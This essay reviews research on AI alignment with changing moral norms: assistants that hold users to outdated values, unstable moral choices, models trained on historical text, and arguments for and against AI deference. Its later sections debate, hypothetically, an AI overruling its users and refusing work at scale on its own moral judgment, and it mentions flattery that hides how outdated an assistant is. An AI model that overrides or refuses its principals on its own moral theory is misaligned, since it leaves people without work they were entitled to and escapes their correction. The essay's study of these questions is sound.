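*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several experiments in which AI changed people's minds. In one, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on a policy issue. In another, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That result is welcome, but an AI that can talk people out of false beliefs could probably also talk some of them out of true beliefs that are unpopular.

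### Assistants that remember who you were

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of people whose personal assistants learn their values. Suppose a woman told her assistant two years ago that mothers of young children should stay at home, and has since begun to doubt it. The assistant still tailors its choice of articles and the wording of its advice to her old view, which pulls her back towards it.

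In the model, each person's values are a point in space, and so is the set of values that would serve that person best in current conditions. Conditions change at speed *v*. People learn from experience at rate *w*, the assistant pulls them towards its picture of them with strength *α*, and it updates that picture at rate *λ*. If conditions change steadily, people end up behind them by a distance of

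(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*).

In the researchers' standard settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If its pull is five times as strong and it learns no faster, the lag is six times as long as without an assistant. An assistant that learns quickly does much less harm.

The researchers also simulated a sudden, large change in conditions. People with weakly influential assistants adapted soon afterwards, while those with strongly influential ones stayed far from the values that would now have served them best. They kept using their assistants heavily because, in this model, people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are out of date. Flattery makes this worse by hiding how out of date the assistant is.

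"Lock-in" is a strong word for this part of the model. When conditions change steadily, people's values change at the same rate but lag behind, and the equations imply that they eventually catch up after a single shock. Moral change slows only when the researchers let institutions respond to what people currently think. People then hold back their institutions, which leaves them less change to adapt to. The researchers call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people's values at the same rate as people learn, and assistants exert no pull, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third with the standard assistant and a seventh with the stronger one.

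The researchers' remedy is an assistant that holds less firmly to its user's values when they no longer fit the conditions. The assistant would have to know which values fit, and moral reformers and their opponents disagree about that. The researchers simply assume in their model that people do well to adapt. They admit that this could be wrong where a society is abandoning human rights, and that an assistant attached to its user's older values might then protect those rights. For example, a German professor in 1935 might have behaved better with an assistant that still held his opinions of 1928.

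### Which answer should an AI learn?

To follow people's moral opinions, an AI first has to find out what they are, and they can change within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they used to drink, and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

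When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time. They did so least when nearly everything favoured one patient and more when the considerations conflicted. Some people also changed how they decided. As the sessions went on, many relied increasingly on the factor they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been getting tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

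This matters to anyone who trains an AI on such choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. The models for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

The participants were members of the public choosing between imaginary patients, and two weeks is too short for a change like the one in Swiss men's views of women's suffrage. But an AI would face the same difficulty in interpreting changes over decades. If an American called homosexuality wrong in 1985 and acceptable in 2005, we couldn't tell from those two answers whether he had learned something or had only stopped arguing for his old view. Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. Reasons would help, but people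 can have many reasons for a wrong view, as slaveholders did.

### Training on nine centuries of text

Another approach is to teach an AI how moral opinion changes. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues assembled 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to adapt Llama 3, a modern language model, to each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They made a large and a small version for each century, 18 models in total, to stand in for people of the past. They scored each model's values on 19 scales, including the weight it gave to authority and to not causing pain.

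They then set other AIs three tasks. The first two were to keep up with values as the centuries passed and to predict where values would go next. In the third, the AI also influenced the simulated people, and it scored well if their values came close to those of later centuries. Some methods learned each century's preferences as they arrived, while others projected the trend forward. Neither kind consistently did better, and a method that did not project the trend scored best on the prediction task. The researchers call these results exploratory.

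The scoring treats later values as better, which is the same circularity that critics find in claims of moral progress. The researchers say they assumed nothing about the direction of progress, but they did assume that it is good to adopt later values early. If the steps had been decades instead of centuries, an AI that adopted eugenics in 1880 could have earned credit for anticipating the views of 1910.

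It is also doubtful how well the simulated people represent their periods. Llama 3 was first trained on the modern internet, so its thirteenth-century version was a modern model with some medieval text added. Qiu and colleagues concede that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that models adapted in this way could imitate period prose well enough to fool an automated judge, but not human readers. They suspected that a convincing model would have to be trained on old text from the start.

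### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have since built such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one trained on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Modern information is hard to keep out, because libraries stamp and annotate old books, and developers often use modern AIs to teach a model to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936.

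The developers of Ranke-4B, a family of historical models, have published sample answers from their 1913 version. It condemned slavery, which by then was illegal in nearly every country. Asked to choose between a man and a woman with the same qualifications for a leadership post, it chose the man. It described homosexual men as ill and recommended confining and caring for them instead of punishing them. The developers selected these few answers, but they are what one would expect from a model that follows the opinion of its time. Reformers had already won the argument over slavery, but not those over women and homosexuality, where the model's answers are wrong by present standards. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report on an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack, makes a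 similar criticism of Talkie, calling it exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline.

Such a model reflects the views of the people who got into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when someone asked 70 copies of Talkie who they were, nearly all said they were men, a surprising number said they lived in London, and typical professions were physician, journalist and gentleman. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of old texts may not be a model of what their writers thought. So an AI trained in this way on Jamaican books from 1800 would have learned the planters' opinions and presented them as the opinions of Jamaica as a whole.

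The printed record may also favour winners. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues used a different kind of model to estimate how strongly American writing since the 1850s has linked more than 20,000 concepts with right and wrong. The losing sides in international conflicts had somewhat worse moral associations than the winners. Sometimes the losers deserved this, as in 1945. But an AI that learns morality from print could easily come to treat the winning side as right because it won.

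Old models may be more useful for correcting people's beliefs about the past. Many people believe morals have declined, although surveys and experiments give little support for this. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model and then guess whether it would call various situations good, bad or neither. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined than the others to think people used to be more moral. The researchers warn that talking to such a model cannot establish what people in 1930 believed.

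### The case for deference

Historians have had two centuries to compare Bentham's conclusions with what came later, so we know something about how his method works in practice. An AI's moral reasoning has no such record. When an AI reaches an unusual moral conclusion, its developers often cannot tell whether it is an insight or an accident of training, and the AI may be unable to tell either.

Most proposed departures from common opinion have probably been bad, so an AI that acted on every one it found convincing would often do harm. It could do better by acting only on the best arguments, but then people who wanted its help with something terrible would have a reason to make their arguments sound good.

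An AI's errors would also repeat wherever people used it. A magistrate with a strange theory of justice harms one town, and the next town can see what went wrong. Britain and the Swiss cantons learned a good deal from places that did things differently. If the same AI advised every magistrate, its mistakes would be the same everywhere, and no town could learn from another that had avoided them.

The most harmful reforms tended to give officials new power over people who could not refuse. An AI that overruled its users because it had a better moral theory would have similar power, even if the theory was good. Voters can remove a government, and enslaved people could at least resist by burning the cane fields, but it is not obvious what people could do about an AI that ran their hospitals and no longer responded to their objections.

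### The case against deference

An AI that defers to present moral opinion takes part in whatever its society is doing wrong. If Williams is right that every society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it, a fully deferential AI will probably help commit it.

Factory farming is the most likely current example. In 2025, Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested how language models treat animals' interests. The models recognized statements that discriminated by species but rarely condemned them. When asked to write freely, they often normalized or excused harm to farmed animals, but refused to do the same for other animals. They showed slightly less prejudice against animals than people do on a standard questionnaire, but were more likely than people to choose to save one human over several animals.

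People still disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters, so this does not prove the models wrong. But the only obvious reason to excuse harm to pigs and not to dogs is that people eat pigs. The imagined AI of 1800 would also have treated a common practice as acceptable because it was common.

Deferring to public opinion does not settle what an AI should say about farming, because people's stated views conflict with what they buy. Most Europeans tell pollsters that farmed animals need better protection, and most of them buy meat from animals that did not have it. An AI would criticize the farms if it followed what people say, but help to design them if it followed what they buy. Its developers have to choose which to follow, and they cannot justify that choice by deferring to public opinion.

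### Deferring in action but not in speech

One compromise is for an AI to act conventionally but argue openly. It might help a farmer plan a legal chicken shed but still tell him, if he asks, that there is a strong case against keeping chickens that way. Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may reach controversial conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should have a very strong default towards behaving conventionally. It should also suspect any of its own reasoning that conflicts seriously with values most people share.

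The shared values the constitution refers to are general ones, such as opposition to exploitation and support for fairness, and many slaveholders would have said they agreed with them. An AI in 1800 with the same instructions could therefore have argued against slavery as the Germantown Quakers did, by starting from principles its users already accepted. But if it also kept to conventional behaviour, it would have continued to help price captives for sale while arguing that slavery was wrong.

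For this reason most people would want the AI to be able to refuse as well. A clerk in 1800 who would not keep a slave ship's accounts left the decision with the owner, who could hire somebody else. Refusal is a much bigger step for an AI that keeps the accounts of every ship in Liverpool, because it could stop the slave trade overnight. That would have been wonderful in 1800, but an AI with the same power in 1910 might have refused to issue marriage licences to people it considered unfit.

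Speech carries a similar but smaller risk. If the AI of 1910 had only argued for eugenics, it might still have persuaded millions of people. But Reginald Punnett could have published his calculation in reply, and people who changed their minds could have voted differently, whereas nobody could have reversed the sterilizations. An AI can therefore be bolder in what it says than in what it does, provided that people can still hear the other side.

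That gives developers a reason to protect dissent. An AI could give the minority's best argument, even when the user seems content with the usual answer. Using several AIs with different outlooks would also help. Tomašev and colleagues model two communities that need opposite values, +1 and −1. If everyone conforms strongly to everyone else, both end up at 0, which suits neither. In another version of the model, a developer's fixed principles make communities more alike even when the communities barely influence each other.

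Soares would like AI developers to go further, and hand decisions about the long-term future to a process that allows for moral growth without favouring anyone's present opinions. A commenter replied that no such process is neutral, because developers choosing one will use their own values to decide whose views count and what makes a change of mind an improvement. The commenter is right, but some processes are much easier to correct than others. A planter and an abolitionist who agreed on nothing else could both have seen the difference between a law that Parliament could repeal and one it could not.

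### Williams's advice

Williams argues that a society cannot always protect itself by avoiding anything that might be seriously wrong. Someone can give up meat in case animals matter, but this approach fails when the possible errors lie in opposite directions. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be failing to rescue people from tyrants, and reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A society also cannot guard against errors that nobody has thought of.

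He therefore recommends investing in the search for errors. Philosophers can't do this alone, because the necessary knowledge is usually scattered across fields. In his example, a philosopher knows that we should protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer can design a net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only if these people talk to one another and somebody persuades the fishermen to use the net. An AI that has read all their work could be very useful, and it could also look for cases where a society's moral verdicts conflict with its maxims. People would still have to decide whether to give up the verdict or the maxim.

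Some of Williams's other suggestions are alarming. He would consider giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more data about people, if there were reason to think this would speed up progress. He would also consider a medical system that aimed to keep people productive instead of prolonging the lives of the old, and schools that concentrated on the most talented children. The eugenicists of 1910 would have liked these ideas. Williams admits that such extreme measures might themselves be mistakes that people later have to reverse.

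Williams's advice about flexibility is safer. He wants societies to save money for moral emergencies, since it would be expensive to retrain half a million meat workers or compensate the victims of some newly recognized wrong. He also wants laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in March 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war. If enough states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prohibited any later amendment giving it that power. Williams thinks even defenders of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong and left a way to change course.

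AI developers could apply the same idea by putting an expiry date on each moral rule they give a model. When a rule expired, they would have to publish their reasons for keeping it and hear objections. The rules would need to expire at different times. Otherwise, a model could lose its rules against helping murderers while a committee was still debating the treatment of farm animals, which would be worse than having slightly outdated rules.
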